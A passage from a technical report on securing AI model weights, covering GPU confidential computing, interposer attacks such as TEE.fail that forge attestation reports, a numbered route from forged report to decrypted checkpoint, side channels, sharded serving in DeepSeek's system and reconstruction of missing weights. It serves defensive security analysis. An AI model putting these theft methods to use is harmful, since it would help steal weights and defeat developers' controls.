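The two sets of results are fairly close, considering the different models and GPUs. Both came from companies that promote the technology and used software already adjusted for confidential mode. The 10 to 20 percent that Jain and colleagues cite is for latency, not throughput. Software versions, answer length and careless testing can account for even larger differences. For example, Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16 percent loss on work that actually lost 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

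Confidential mode makes loading much slower because the CPU encrypts the data for each GPU on a single core. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, against 51.6 without confidential mode. Filling one GPU with 125 GB of the example model would therefore take 12 to 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. The GPUs can load in parallel, and a server that then runs for weeks loses almost no time. The delay matters more for services that load models on demand.

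### Who uses it to protect weights

In September 2025, only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100 in confidential mode for production use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. Corvex, a smaller AI cloud company, completed a production deployment on B200 servers with encrypted NVLink in March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, which repeats the company's own account.

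NVIDIA also offers a version for Kubernetes. Its *Release Notes* describe a tested design that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines, so that a company can protect its models on infrastructure it does not trust. The first release supports the H100 and H200.

These products show that a company could protect its weights this way, but it is unclear which AI developers, if any, use them for their most valuable models. Jain and colleagues write that most serving still runs without confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their study of confidential serving in 2025, and the research organization RAND recommends the technology for protecting weights, but neither shows that a developer has deployed it.

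The size of those models is one likely reason. Until NVIDIA supported several Blackwell GPUs per virtual machine, a model running in confidential mode on Blackwell had to fit in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200. Hopper's eight-GPU mode allowed larger models, but only with NVLink unencrypted. Eight B200s now provide about 1.46 TB, enough for the 1 TB example and users' conversations. Running a model across several servers remains difficult, because without GPUDirect RDMA the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which would probably be greatest for large training runs, where thousands of GPUs exchange data at every step.

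The mode is most useful to a developer that runs its model on someone else's servers, such as a cloud provider's or a customer's. The developer can release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, and the host's administrators never receive it. A company that owns its servers gains less because it already controls the hypervisor. Its main benefit is protection from its own staff and from intruders who gain root on a host.

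## Breaking confidential computing with a memory interposer: TEE.fail

In confidential computing, the owner of the weights relies on a signed report to decide whether to release the decryption key. An attacker who can forge that report can get the key without breaking the GPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts a signing key from an Intel server by recording the traffic to its memory. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, such as a confidential virtual machine.

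### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Someone who taps the wires to a confidential virtual machine's RAM records only ciphertext. But the encryption in current Intel and AMD servers is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general form:

$$C = E\big(M \oplus T(a)\big) \oplus T(a)$$

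Here *M* is the data, *a* is its address, *T* turns the address into a mask, and *E* is AES encryption with a secret key. If a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 to the same address, an observer might see the ciphertexts X, Y and X. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the first and last values were equal.

Intel's older desktop and laptop processors supported SGX, which protects part of a program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. Their memory encryption mixed in a number that changed on every write, so writing the same data to the same address twice produced different ciphertexts. The processor had to store that number for each block and fetch it along with the data. If it took 7 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, a server with 1 TB of RAM would need about 110 GB for these numbers.

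Intel gave up this protection to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the researchers behind the attack. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending against such attacks, adds that Intel has discontinued the older version of SGX, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic.

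### Recovering the signing key

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals to a logic analyzer, which records them. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* demonstrated this kind of attack on SGX in 2020, with equipment that Chuang and colleagues put at about $170,000. They built theirs for DDR5, the current type of server memory, for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated logic analyzer.

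The TEE.fail interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for these protections. The researchers therefore modified the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the CPU's caches to force the data across the bus, and stopped the enclave at chosen moments. The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack, presumably not counting the time needed to fit the interposer.

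The attack targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program whose signing key Intel has certified. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on it. To sign something, the program multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by a secret one-time number *k*. It saves time by computing a table of small multiples of the point, then using a few bits of *k* at a time to choose an entry. With 4 bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 choices.

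Anyone can calculate the entries, so only the choices are secret. Chuang and colleagues collected the ciphertexts that the entries produce and matched the chosen entry to one of them, which revealed a few bits of *k*. Once they had all of *k*, the signature gave them the signing key *d* through the standard equation for this type of signature:

$$d = \frac{s\,k - z}{r} \bmod n$$

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, *z* is a hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. The attack needed only one signature. The server had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation system rated it as fully trusted.

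They also attacked a server with AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding. It stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read that ciphertext on the memory bus. They recovered a signing key that the encryption library OpenSSL was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

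### From a forged report to the weights

With the Intel key, the team could sign reports about confidential virtual machines that didn't exist, and could do so on any CPU. An attacker could use this to get a model's weights as follows:

1. The attacker runs an ordinary program, with no protection, and asks the owner's key service for the checkpoint's decryption key.
2. The service asks for a CPU report. The attacker signs one that lists exactly the software the owner expects.
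3. The service asks for a GPU report. The attacker gets a genuine one from an NVIDIA GPU running in confidential mode in another computer.
4. Both signatures are valid, so the service releases the key.
5. The attacker downloads the encrypted checkpoint and decrypts it.

The computer that receives the weights doesn't need a GPU, because the attacker only has to save them to a disk.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the first part of this on dstack, software from Phala Network that runs containers in TDX virtual machines. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, then ran a programming notebook host and a language model front end without any protection. They did not extract a key from a GPU, read its memory or steal a model. The release of the checkpoint key is therefore an inference, but a small one, because a key service that relies on attestation has no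 other evidence to check.

NVIDIA could make borrowed reports harder to use by having the GPU sign a statement of which virtual machine it serves, but this would not protect the weights. In the loading process described earlier, the virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint before the GPU receives anything, so an attacker with a real GPU and a fake virtual machine would still get the plaintext.

An attacker can also take a secret from a genuine virtual machine or enclave without attacking attestation. Chuang and colleagues did this to a node of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private. They extracted the private key that the node used for key exchange, then used it to get the network's master key. If an owner's key service sends the checkpoint key through a similar exchange, the same attack might recover it.

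The practical danger is to the keys, since reading the weights themselves from the memory bus would be much harder. A 16-byte block holds eight half-precision weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible bit patterns, far too many to match against a list of known ciphertexts. Intel describes the method as one for low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related interposer attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers developed WireTap, then extended it to DDR5 in TEE.fail, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). A separate team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). Both attacks used DDR4, the previous generation of memory.

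WireTap also read ciphertext without changing it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that getting an SGX signing key took less than 45 minutes and under $1,000 of hardware, and that Intel's verification software accepted the forged reports. The team used one to join Secret's test network, which sent them the secret seed its encryption depends on. This is the closest published parallel to a key service releasing a model's key.

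Battering RAM uses an interposer that alters memory traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in the chips. An attacker who can use one address can then reach data stored under the other. On SGX, this let the researchers read and write protected memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP, and that the same researchers had earlier attacked AMD's protections with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD answered that earlier attack with software fixes, but KU Leuven says the new module, which costs less than 50 euros, bypasses them.

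Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks memory for unauthorized changes, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail from recording ciphertext, because neither has to alter memory to do so.

### HyperTheft: a substitute for the weights

HyperTheft uses the same weakness to attack the model instead of a key. Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor and can read a virtual machine's ciphertext, which was possible on AMD servers without Ciphertext Hiding. At each address where the model writes its intermediate results, the attacker records a 1 if the ciphertext stays the same between two writes and a 0 if it changes.

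The pattern of ones and zeros reflects calculations that depend on the weights. It doesn't expose the weights directly, because the program loads them before it starts calculating. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network on patterns from their own models. Given such a pattern, the network generates weights for a new, usually simpler, model that does the same task. HyperTheft therefore produces a working substitute rather than recovering the original weights.

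| Original model and task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, two kinds of handwritten digit | 94–98% | 87–89% |
| ResNet, two kinds of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| ResNet, two kinds of photograph (CIFAR10) | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet, ten kinds of photograph (ImageNet) | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 substitutes voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

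The results are good for an attacker who never queries the original model, but part of the evidence comes from a simulation. The tool for recording ciphertext in detail did not work with AMD's latest firmware, so the team simulated its output for most models. For a larger image model, a vision transformer, they used a coarser tool and recovered substitutes only for its attention layers. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) add in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that a processor microcode update can block the leak HyperTheft used on AMD machines.

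The method would also be hard to extend to a large language model. When there are more than two possible answers, it needs a separate substitute for each, and a language model may choose each token from 100,000 or more options. When a model runs on a GPU in confidential mode, most intermediate results stay in the GPU's own memory, where neither the hypervisor nor an interposer on the host's RAM could observe them.

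### Attacks that need only software

An attack on a confidential virtual machine that requires no soldering would be more dangerous for a large cloud. The most serious such attack for model weights targets AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract, using only software, the secret seed for the key that signs Milan's attestation reports. An attacker with that seed could presumably forge reports much as the TEE.fail team did, and might be able to claim the firmware was up to date.

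Two other attacks also get around SEV-SNP. Fabricked bypasses the hardware's protection by changing how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. Takekoshi and colleagues found that the startup report leaves out certain tables that the host uses to describe its hardware to the virtual machine. A malicious host can use these tables to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel, where that code could read the decrypted weights. The owner would not detect the change by checking the startup report.

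An attack called TDXRay recovers what users type to a model running on Intel's TDX. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attacker's software on the host watches which parts of a table the tokenizer reads as it splits text into tokens. The memory stays encrypted, but the sequence of reads reveals the prompt, and the reconstructions were more than 90 percent similar to the originals. The method works much better on prompts than on weights, because a model typically reads its weights in the same order whatever the user types.

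Other side channels reveal part of a model running on the CPU. Park and colleagues interrupted an SGX enclave after each instruction and used the delays to reconstruct model structures, with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy depending on the software library. They did not recover weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered the first layer's weights from SGX, with an average error below 1 percent, by observing memory accesses that depended on the values being computed. None of these studies extracted the weights of a large language model from a GPU in confidential mode.

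No patch can protect a server against an interposer. Vendors can often patch flaws in software and firmware, and model owners can refuse keys to unpatched machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review of Intel's TDX software, reports bugs that Intel can fix and working exploits developed for testing.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a flaw it has to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel says it had already set out this limit in a 2021 publication.

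Cloud providers guard their buildings, and an attacker would have to open a server there, fit the interposer, connect an analyzer and change the kernel without anyone noticing. The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, a system for assembling blockchain transactions. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a non-production copy in a laboratory and that the attack did not change its security assumptions.

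Guards protect only the servers inside the building, though. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use it to forge a report for the owner's key service. To prevent this, the service would have to reject reports from machines it doesn't recognize, even valid ones. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports a similar objection from Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, that users don't know where the hardware is.

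Intel says companies can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates during attestation. Chuang and colleagues recommend either checking that a machine is in a secure cloud or keeping a list of approved CPUs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations vouch for their own machines. A developer with a few thousand serving hosts could maintain a list of approved CPUs without much trouble, but it would have to add each replacement CPU, and its key service would have to check the list before releasing a key.

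| Attacker | Without a list of approved machines | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with their own server | Can forge a report, but still needs the encrypted checkpoint and access to the key service | Excluded |
| Data-center insider | Can forge a report from a server at home | Must attack an approved server inside the building |
| Customer who hosts the machine | Can forge a report or attack the machine | Can attack the approved machine |

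With a list, an insider at a well-run cloud would find the attack difficult. Fitting an interposer means shutting the server down and opening it, so the provider would see it go offline. The technician who can do that often has no administrator access, and the administrator may never enter the building. Cameras, a rule that two people must be present and a check of each server after repairs would make the attack harder still. But all of these are the operator's own precautions. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists a privileged insider among the attackers the technology should keep out, and describes its purpose as replacing trust in an operator's policies with protection built into the chip. Against an insider with an interposer, the weights depend on the operator's policies again. Those policies offer even less protection if the operator itself wants the weights or a government orders it to open a server.

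A customer who hosts the machine already meets both of the attack's conditions, because they own the server and control its operating system. They can also work on it in private for weeks. A list of approved machines doesn't help, since the developer has to approve this one for the customer to use the model. The developer could require a sealed cabinet or regular inspections, but these also depend on physical security in a building the customer controls. The attack equipment costs less than $1,000, which is little deterrent when the model cost millions of dollars to train.

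## Sharded weights: what one host holds in DeepSeek's serving system

An intruder who takes over one host by any of the methods described so far gets only the weights that host holds or can fetch. Many large models run on several hosts at once, each holding a part of the weights called a shard. Operators split the weights for speed and because the model may not fit in one host's GPU memory, but the split could also limit theft.

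*Day 6*, an early 2025 overview by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail the layout of the system that served its V3 and R1 models, which share one design. Anyone can download these models, so DeepSeek had no reason to arrange its hosts to prevent theft. The layout is still a good example of what a developer with secret weights might use.

### How V3 divides its work

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called routed experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through a shared expert and the attention layers, which relate the token to the text before it.

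DeepSeek doesn't say how many weights each host holds, but the model's dimensions give a good estimate. *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party page about V3's successor, lists V3's 61 layers, 7,168 numbers to represent each token, and experts 2,048 numbers wide. Three of the layers have no experts. An expert consists of three matrices, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million. All the routed experts together have

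$$256 \times 58 \times 44\ \text{million} \approx 654\ \text{billion}$$

weights, about 97 percent of the model. The attention layers, the shared experts and everything else make up the remaining 17 billion.

### What one host holds

DeepSeek processes prompts and generates answers on separate groups of eight-GPU hosts. A prompt-processing unit has 4 hosts and an answer-generating unit has 18. Every GPU keeps a full copy of the attention layers and shared experts, while the unit's GPUs divide the routed experts among them. DeepSeek adds 32 extra copies of routed experts per layer, for a total of 288, so that two GPUs can share the work of a heavily used expert.

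In a prompt-processing unit, 32 GPUs hold 9 experts each per layer, so a host with eight GPUs holds at most 72 of the layer's 256 experts. In an answer-generating unit, 144 GPUs hold 2 each, so a host holds at most 16. Either number can be lower because a host may hold two copies of the same expert.

If each host also holds all of the other 17 billion weights, a prompt-processing host has about 201 billion different weights, or 30 percent of the model. An answer-generating host has about 58 billion, or 9 percent. In a 1 TB model with the same proportions, the two shards would be about 300 GB and 86 GB.

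Spreading the experts across many GPUs keeps each shard small, and for a model like DeepSeek's it also makes serving faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang rebuilt the system with open-source software. Nine hosts generated answers 5.2 times as fast per host as a layout that split each matrix across 16 GPUs. Each GPU held fewer weights, which left more memory for users' conversations.

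### Other ways to divide a model

Operators can also split a model by layer, giving each group of GPUs a consecutive block of complete layers. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes splitting DeepSeek's newer model into two or four such blocks to process prompts. Splitting each matrix instead gives every GPU a slice of every layer.

| Layout | Hosts per copy | What one host holds | Share of the weights |
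|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, processing prompts | 4 | Up to 72 of 256 experts per layer, plus all other weights | 30% |
| DeepSeek, generating answers | 18 | Up to 16 of 256 experts per layer, plus all other weights | 9% |
| LMSYS, generating answers | 9 | Up to 32 of 256 experts per layer, plus all other weights | 15% |
| Split by layer | 4 | A quarter of the layers, complete | About 25% |
| Split within each matrix | 2 | Half of every matrix | About 50% |
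| One large host | 1 | Everything | 100% |

Newer GPUs make the case in the last row more common. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives settings for running that model on a single host with eight H200 GPUs. The model fits partly because its expert weights take up only half a byte each.

Splitting a model across hosts limits exposure less in a rack such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, where NVLink connects all 72 GPUs across 18 servers. If the rack ran one copy of V3, each server's GPUs would hold about 9 percent of it. But the FlashBoot study showed on a similar rack that a program with the right permissions can copy weights from a GPU in another server in under a second.

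### Can one host read the rest?

Even if a host's GPUs hold only 9 percent of the model, its software may be able to read all of it. DeepSeek doesn't say which files its hosts can open or whether they share credentials, but the hosts load checkpoints through 3FS, a file system DeepSeek built to pool a cluster's drives. A single host has read other data from 3FS at more than 40 GiB per second. At that speed, it could read a 671 GB checkpoint in about 16 seconds.

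DeepSeek also assigns more hosts to serving during the day and returns some to research and training at night. The permissions on those hosts must either change with each move or cover both jobs, and the second option is simpler to run.

Load balancing is another reason a host may need access to weights it isn't using. As users' questions change, some experts get busier, and the operator has to move them. LMSYS explains that SGLang either reads expert weights from disk into host RAM in advance or keeps them in files that the program can read directly. With either method, a host that generates answers could have most of the model in plaintext outside its GPUs. The serving program vLLM instead moves weights between GPUs, so a host doesn't need the full checkpoint for rebalancing.

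Even then, an intruder who stays on one host sees different experts over time. If each shuffle gave the host a new random 16 of the 256 experts in every layer, about 4 percent of the model's 14,848 routed experts would still not have appeared there after 50 shuffles, and only about one expert after 150. Real balancing is less random and often moves only a few experts, so collecting them all would take longer. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a version that keeps experts on the same host if the model often uses them together, which would slow the intruder further.

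### How many hosts complete the set?

An intruder who can choose which hosts to compromise needs all four hosts in a prompt-processing unit to get the full weights, since three hold at most 216 of the 256 experts in a layer. The intruder would need at least 16 of the 18 answer-generating hosts, and probably all of them, because nearly every host will hold the only copy of some expert in some layer.

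DeepSeek used up to 278 hosts for V3 and R1 on the day it described. An intruder who broke into hosts at random would often find a shard they already had. If every unit arranged its experts in the same way, the intruder would need on average about 8 prompt-processing hosts to collect all four shards, or about 63 answer-generating hosts to collect all 18.

These numbers help the defender only if breaking into one host doesn't make it easier to break into the others. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one host. If the 18 attempts were independent, the chance that all of them succeed would be one in 10¹⁸. It would be 10 percent if the same flaw or stolen account gave access to every host. Hosts in one cluster usually run the same software and have the same administrators, so the true figure is probably much closer to 10 percent.

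An operator could make the hosts more independent by encrypting each expert with its own key. A key service would give each host only the keys for its own shard and refuse any host that requested too many different ones. When the balancer moved an expert, the new host would need another key. Separate teams could administer different groups of hosts, so that no single account could reach a complete set of experts. An intruder would then have to break into the key service or enough hosts to collect them all. DeepSeek describes nothing like this, and a company that publishes its weights wouldn't need it.

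### Making old shards useless

Weights don't change during serving, so shards that an intruder collects in different weeks still fit together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to train models together on pooled computers without any participant being able to take the whole model.

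They first estimate how easily a dishonest participant could collect the set by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. If the attacker controls a fraction *p* of the computers, and the system runs *R* copies of a model split into *S* blocks of layers, the chance of having seen every block after *T* periods is roughly

$$P \approx (pRT)^S$$

With 0.1 percent of the computers, ten copies and four blocks, the chance after 20 periods is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The formula is accurate only while *pRT* is small. For 200 periods, a direct calculation gives about 56 percent. Splitting the model therefore only delays a patient attacker.

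Their defense changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between blocks in ways that cancel out. For example, suppose one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The system can double the 6 to 12 and halve the 5 to 2.5 without changing the total. Later it multiplies the 12 by 4 and divides the 2.5 by 4, which gives 48 and 0.625. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 gets 7.5 instead of 30. Instead of single numbers, the real system uses large random matrices, which it deletes after each change.

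Long and colleagues estimated that a change every 30 seconds would add about 3 percent to response times and use 10 percent more GPU memory for a model with one billion weights. They tested the method only in simulations on one machine. The method would not stop an intruder who copied every shard between two changes, which a stolen administrator account might allow.

### What a partial set is worth

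With 16 of 256 experts, a stolen model would rarely have the ones it needed. If V3 chose each token's eight experts evenly, an answer-generating host would have none of them in about 59 percent of the layers. A prompt-processing host would have a little over two of the eight on average. A thief could force the model to choose among the experts it has, but they would be processing text they weren't trained to handle.

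When engineers shrink a model by removing layers or experts, they choose parts it can do without and often retrain what remains, and some models lose little quality. A thief who copies the weights on one host gets only the parts stored there, which were not chosen to work without the rest.

Long and colleagues measured how much a damaged set of weights helps with retraining. They made every pair of neighboring layers incompatible in a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, as if a thief had collected the layers at different times. Before retraining, the model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a fixed level of quality took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a new model to the same level.

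The result applies only loosely to DeepSeek's system, because that thief had every weight in the wrong form, while someone who steals from one DeepSeek host gets about 9 percent of the weights in the right form. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, so a partial set of weights that saved 40 percent of that run would be worth about $2.2 million. The weights from a single host would presumably save less.

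Although the host has only a shard of the weights, its software and configuration show the model's complete design. The $5.6 million training cost excludes the research and smaller experiments that led to that design, so the design could be worth more to a rival developer than the shard.

### Solving for the missing weights

Hosts that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, called activations, and these can reveal weights that a host doesn't hold. If the missing part is a single matrix, an attacker who sees its inputs and outputs can calculate it exactly. In the earlier example of an accelerator writing results to shared RAM, inputs 5 and 7 produced 31, and inputs 1 and 1 produced 5. With unknown weights *w*₁ and *w*₂:

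$$5w_1 + 7w_2 = 31 \qquad\qquad w_1 + w_2 = 5$$

Subtracting five times the second equation from the first leaves 2*w*₂ = 6. So *w*₂ is 3, and the second equation then gives *w*₁ = 2.

A matrix that takes *n* numbers as input needs *n* such examples, and they must be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the attacker writes the inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the rows of *Y*, the weights are

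$$W = X^{-1}\,Y$$

Each token supplies one example, so for a matrix with V3's 7,168 inputs, the attacker needs at least 7,168 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words of text. DeepSeek's hosts round some activations to 8 bits before sending them, so the attacker would need more examples and would get approximate weights.

Long and colleagues note that the same calculation could also be used against their own defense. If the same text passed through the system before and after a change, a participant who saw both sets of activations could solve for the matrix that connects the old weights to the new ones. They argue that an attacker couldn't easily arrange this.

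Most of V3 isn't a chain of plain matrices, though. An expert multiplies a token's numbers by two matrices, passes one result through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two results together and then applies a third matrix. Other hosts have access only to the input to the first two matrices and the output of the third. Because the steps in between are nonlinear, these examples no longer give the attacker equations that can be solved directly. Attention layers also contain nonlinear steps.

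An attacker could instead train a new network to imitate each missing expert. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the model sends each new token to different experts on different GPUs at every layer. The host that sent the token gets the results back. A DeepSeek host that generates answers handles about 14,800 tokens per second, and an average expert receives one in 32 of them. If each expert's result came back separately, the host would receive about 460 training examples per second for every expert, or 40 million a day.

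Each expert has only 44 million weights, and an attacker could train an imitation of each one separately, which is far easier than training a whole model. Saving every example would take about 100 GB per second, so the attacker would have to keep a small sample. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large model, and small errors in thousands of imitations might add up. Still, an attacker on one host with 9 percent of the weights may see enough to approximate much of the rest.

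Splitting a model by layer exposes less in this respect. In a chain of four hosts, the second host receives the first block's output and sends the third block its input, but it has both the input and output of only its own block. To imitate another host's block, an attacker would need access to the hosts on both sides of it.

### Splitting each weight into random shares

In all of these layouts, a host holds real weights, even if only some of them. With secret sharing, it holds only random-looking numbers. To hide a weight of 7, the owner picks a random number, say 19, and gives it to one host. The other host gets −12, since 7 = 19 − 12. For an input of 3, the first host calculates 57 and the second −36, and the sum is the correct answer:

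$$57 - 36 = 21$$

So that neither share reveals anything, the owner draws the random number uniformly from a fixed range, and sums that pass the end of the range wrap around to the start, like hours on a clock.

The range has to be large enough to hold the results. Adding up 7,168 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 29 bits, so each share would need around 32 bits instead of the 8 bits of the original weight. In a simple version, each host would hold 4 TB for the 1 TB example, and the two hosts together would do twice as many multiplications as they would with unshared weights. GPUs are also much slower at exact 32-bit multiplication than at the low-precision arithmetic that language models normally use.

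The nonlinear steps cause a bigger problem. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, which would leave 21 unchanged. If the two hosts applied it separately to 57 and −36, they would get 57 and 0, which add up to 57 instead of 21. One host therefore has to combine the two results first, which reveals that an input of 3 produced 21, so the weight must be 7. With real matrices, the host would need a few thousand tokens to do the same calculation. Secret sharing of the weights alone therefore gives little protection against a host with access to the activations.

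To close this gap, the owner can split the inputs into shares too and never combine the results on one host. If 3 becomes 5 − 2, the product (19 − 12) × (5 − 2) includes 19 × −2 and −12 × 5, and neither host has both numbers for either term. The hosts can compute these terms using random numbers prepared in advance, but they have to exchange messages for every matrix multiplication and many more for every nonlinear step. Long and colleagues call cryptographic methods of this kind prohibitively expensive at scale but give no measurements.

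Secret sharing adds much less overhead for a stored checkpoint than for weights in use, because nobody has to compute with the stored shares. Two storage services under different administrators could each hold one share, and a thief would need both. The host that loads the model would still combine the shares in its own memory.

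## Weights on a machine the attacker owns: Widevine and white-box cryptography

Most of the defenses described so far assume that the developer, or a provider it trusts, controls the machine that runs the model. A company that builds a model into a phone app, or sells one to run on customers' own servers, gives up that control. The owner of the device can read its memory, replace its software and open its case, and can take as long as they like.

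Streaming companies have the same problem with films, because the viewer's device has to decrypt a film to show it. Google's Widevine is the most widely used protection against copying. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) report in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* that it is on more than five billion devices and that services including Netflix and Disney+ rely on it.

### How Widevine protects a film

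Widevine is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what people can do with files on their own devices. The streaming service encrypts the film, and a license server decides which devices get the key. Patat and colleagues took apart the Android version and found that each device works through a chain of keys:

1. The device holds a root key, a 128-bit AES key in a 128-byte record called the keybox.
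2. It uses the root key to get a longer-lasting device key from a provisioning server.
3. When the viewer presses play, the device signs a request with its device key. The license server replies with the film's own key, encrypted so that only this device can read it.
4. The device decrypts the film and plays it.

Anyone who has the root key can work through the chain of keys and decrypt the film. Widevine therefore has security levels, which differ in how well the device hides its keys and the decrypted film, and Android uses two of them.

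At the higher level, L1, the phone decrypts and processes the video inside a trusted execution environment. L3, the lowest level, is for devices without such an environment. It runs as ordinary software, and its only defense is obfuscation, which means deliberately making the code hard to follow. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (2023) explains that the chip's manufacturer writes the decryption code for L1 and Google writes it for L3. Widevine allows high-definition video only at L1.

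### Merging a key into lookup tables

Software on an L3 device has to use a key without letting the device's owner see it. White-box cryptography tries to make this possible. *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen et al., 2002) assumes an attacker who can watch every step of a program and change anything in it. Such an attacker can easily get the key from an ordinary AES program, because the key is in memory whenever the program uses it.

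AES repeatedly combines each byte *x* of the data with a byte *k* of the key, then replaces the result using a fixed public table, *S*. Chow and colleagues calculated the outcome in advance for all 256 values of *x* and stored only the results:

$$T(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

The program can now look up *T(x)* without using *k*. But this alone doesn't hide *k*, because *S* is public and anyone can work backward from *T* to *k*. The design therefore randomly scrambles each table's output, and the next table undoes the scrambling.

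For example, suppose a cipher works on single digits. It adds a secret key, 4, then multiplies by 3, keeping only the last digit each time. An input of 5 becomes 9 and then 7. If the program stored the addition as a table, the entry for 0 would be 4, which is the key. The designer could scramble the addition table by writing 2 in place of 9 and 6 in place of 4, and change the multiplication table to match. An input of 5 would then become 2 and still end as 7, but the entry for 0 would be 6. Any of the ten possible keys could have produced the scrambled addition table, so an attacker with only that table learns nothing about the key.

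A single table for the whole cipher would be safer because it would have no intermediate steps for an attacker to study, but Chow and colleagues calculated that it would take up about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. Their design instead uses about 3,000 small tables totaling 770,048 bytes. They did not expect a perfect long-term defense and aimed only for a practical level of protection.

### Getting the key back out

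The design was broken after about two years. *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2005), presented in 2004, describes an attack that recovers the whole key by studying tables in combination. In the digit example, an attacker can send 0 through both tables, which cancels out the scrambling between them, and get 2. Only a key of 4 gives that result, because 4 × 3 is 12, which ends in 2.

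The real design is harder to attack, because it also scrambles what enters and leaves each pair of steps. If *X* and *Y* are two steps of the cipher, and *F*, *G* and *H* are scrambles, then

$$(H \circ Y \circ G^{-1}) \circ (G \circ X \circ F^{-1}) = H \circ (Y \circ X) \circ F^{-1}$$

*G* disappears, but *F* and *H* remain. Billet and colleagues removed them by trying all 256 values of one input byte while holding the others fixed, and comparing the results. The attack uses three consecutive rounds of the cipher, very little memory and fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. An ordinary computer can do that many simple steps in seconds.

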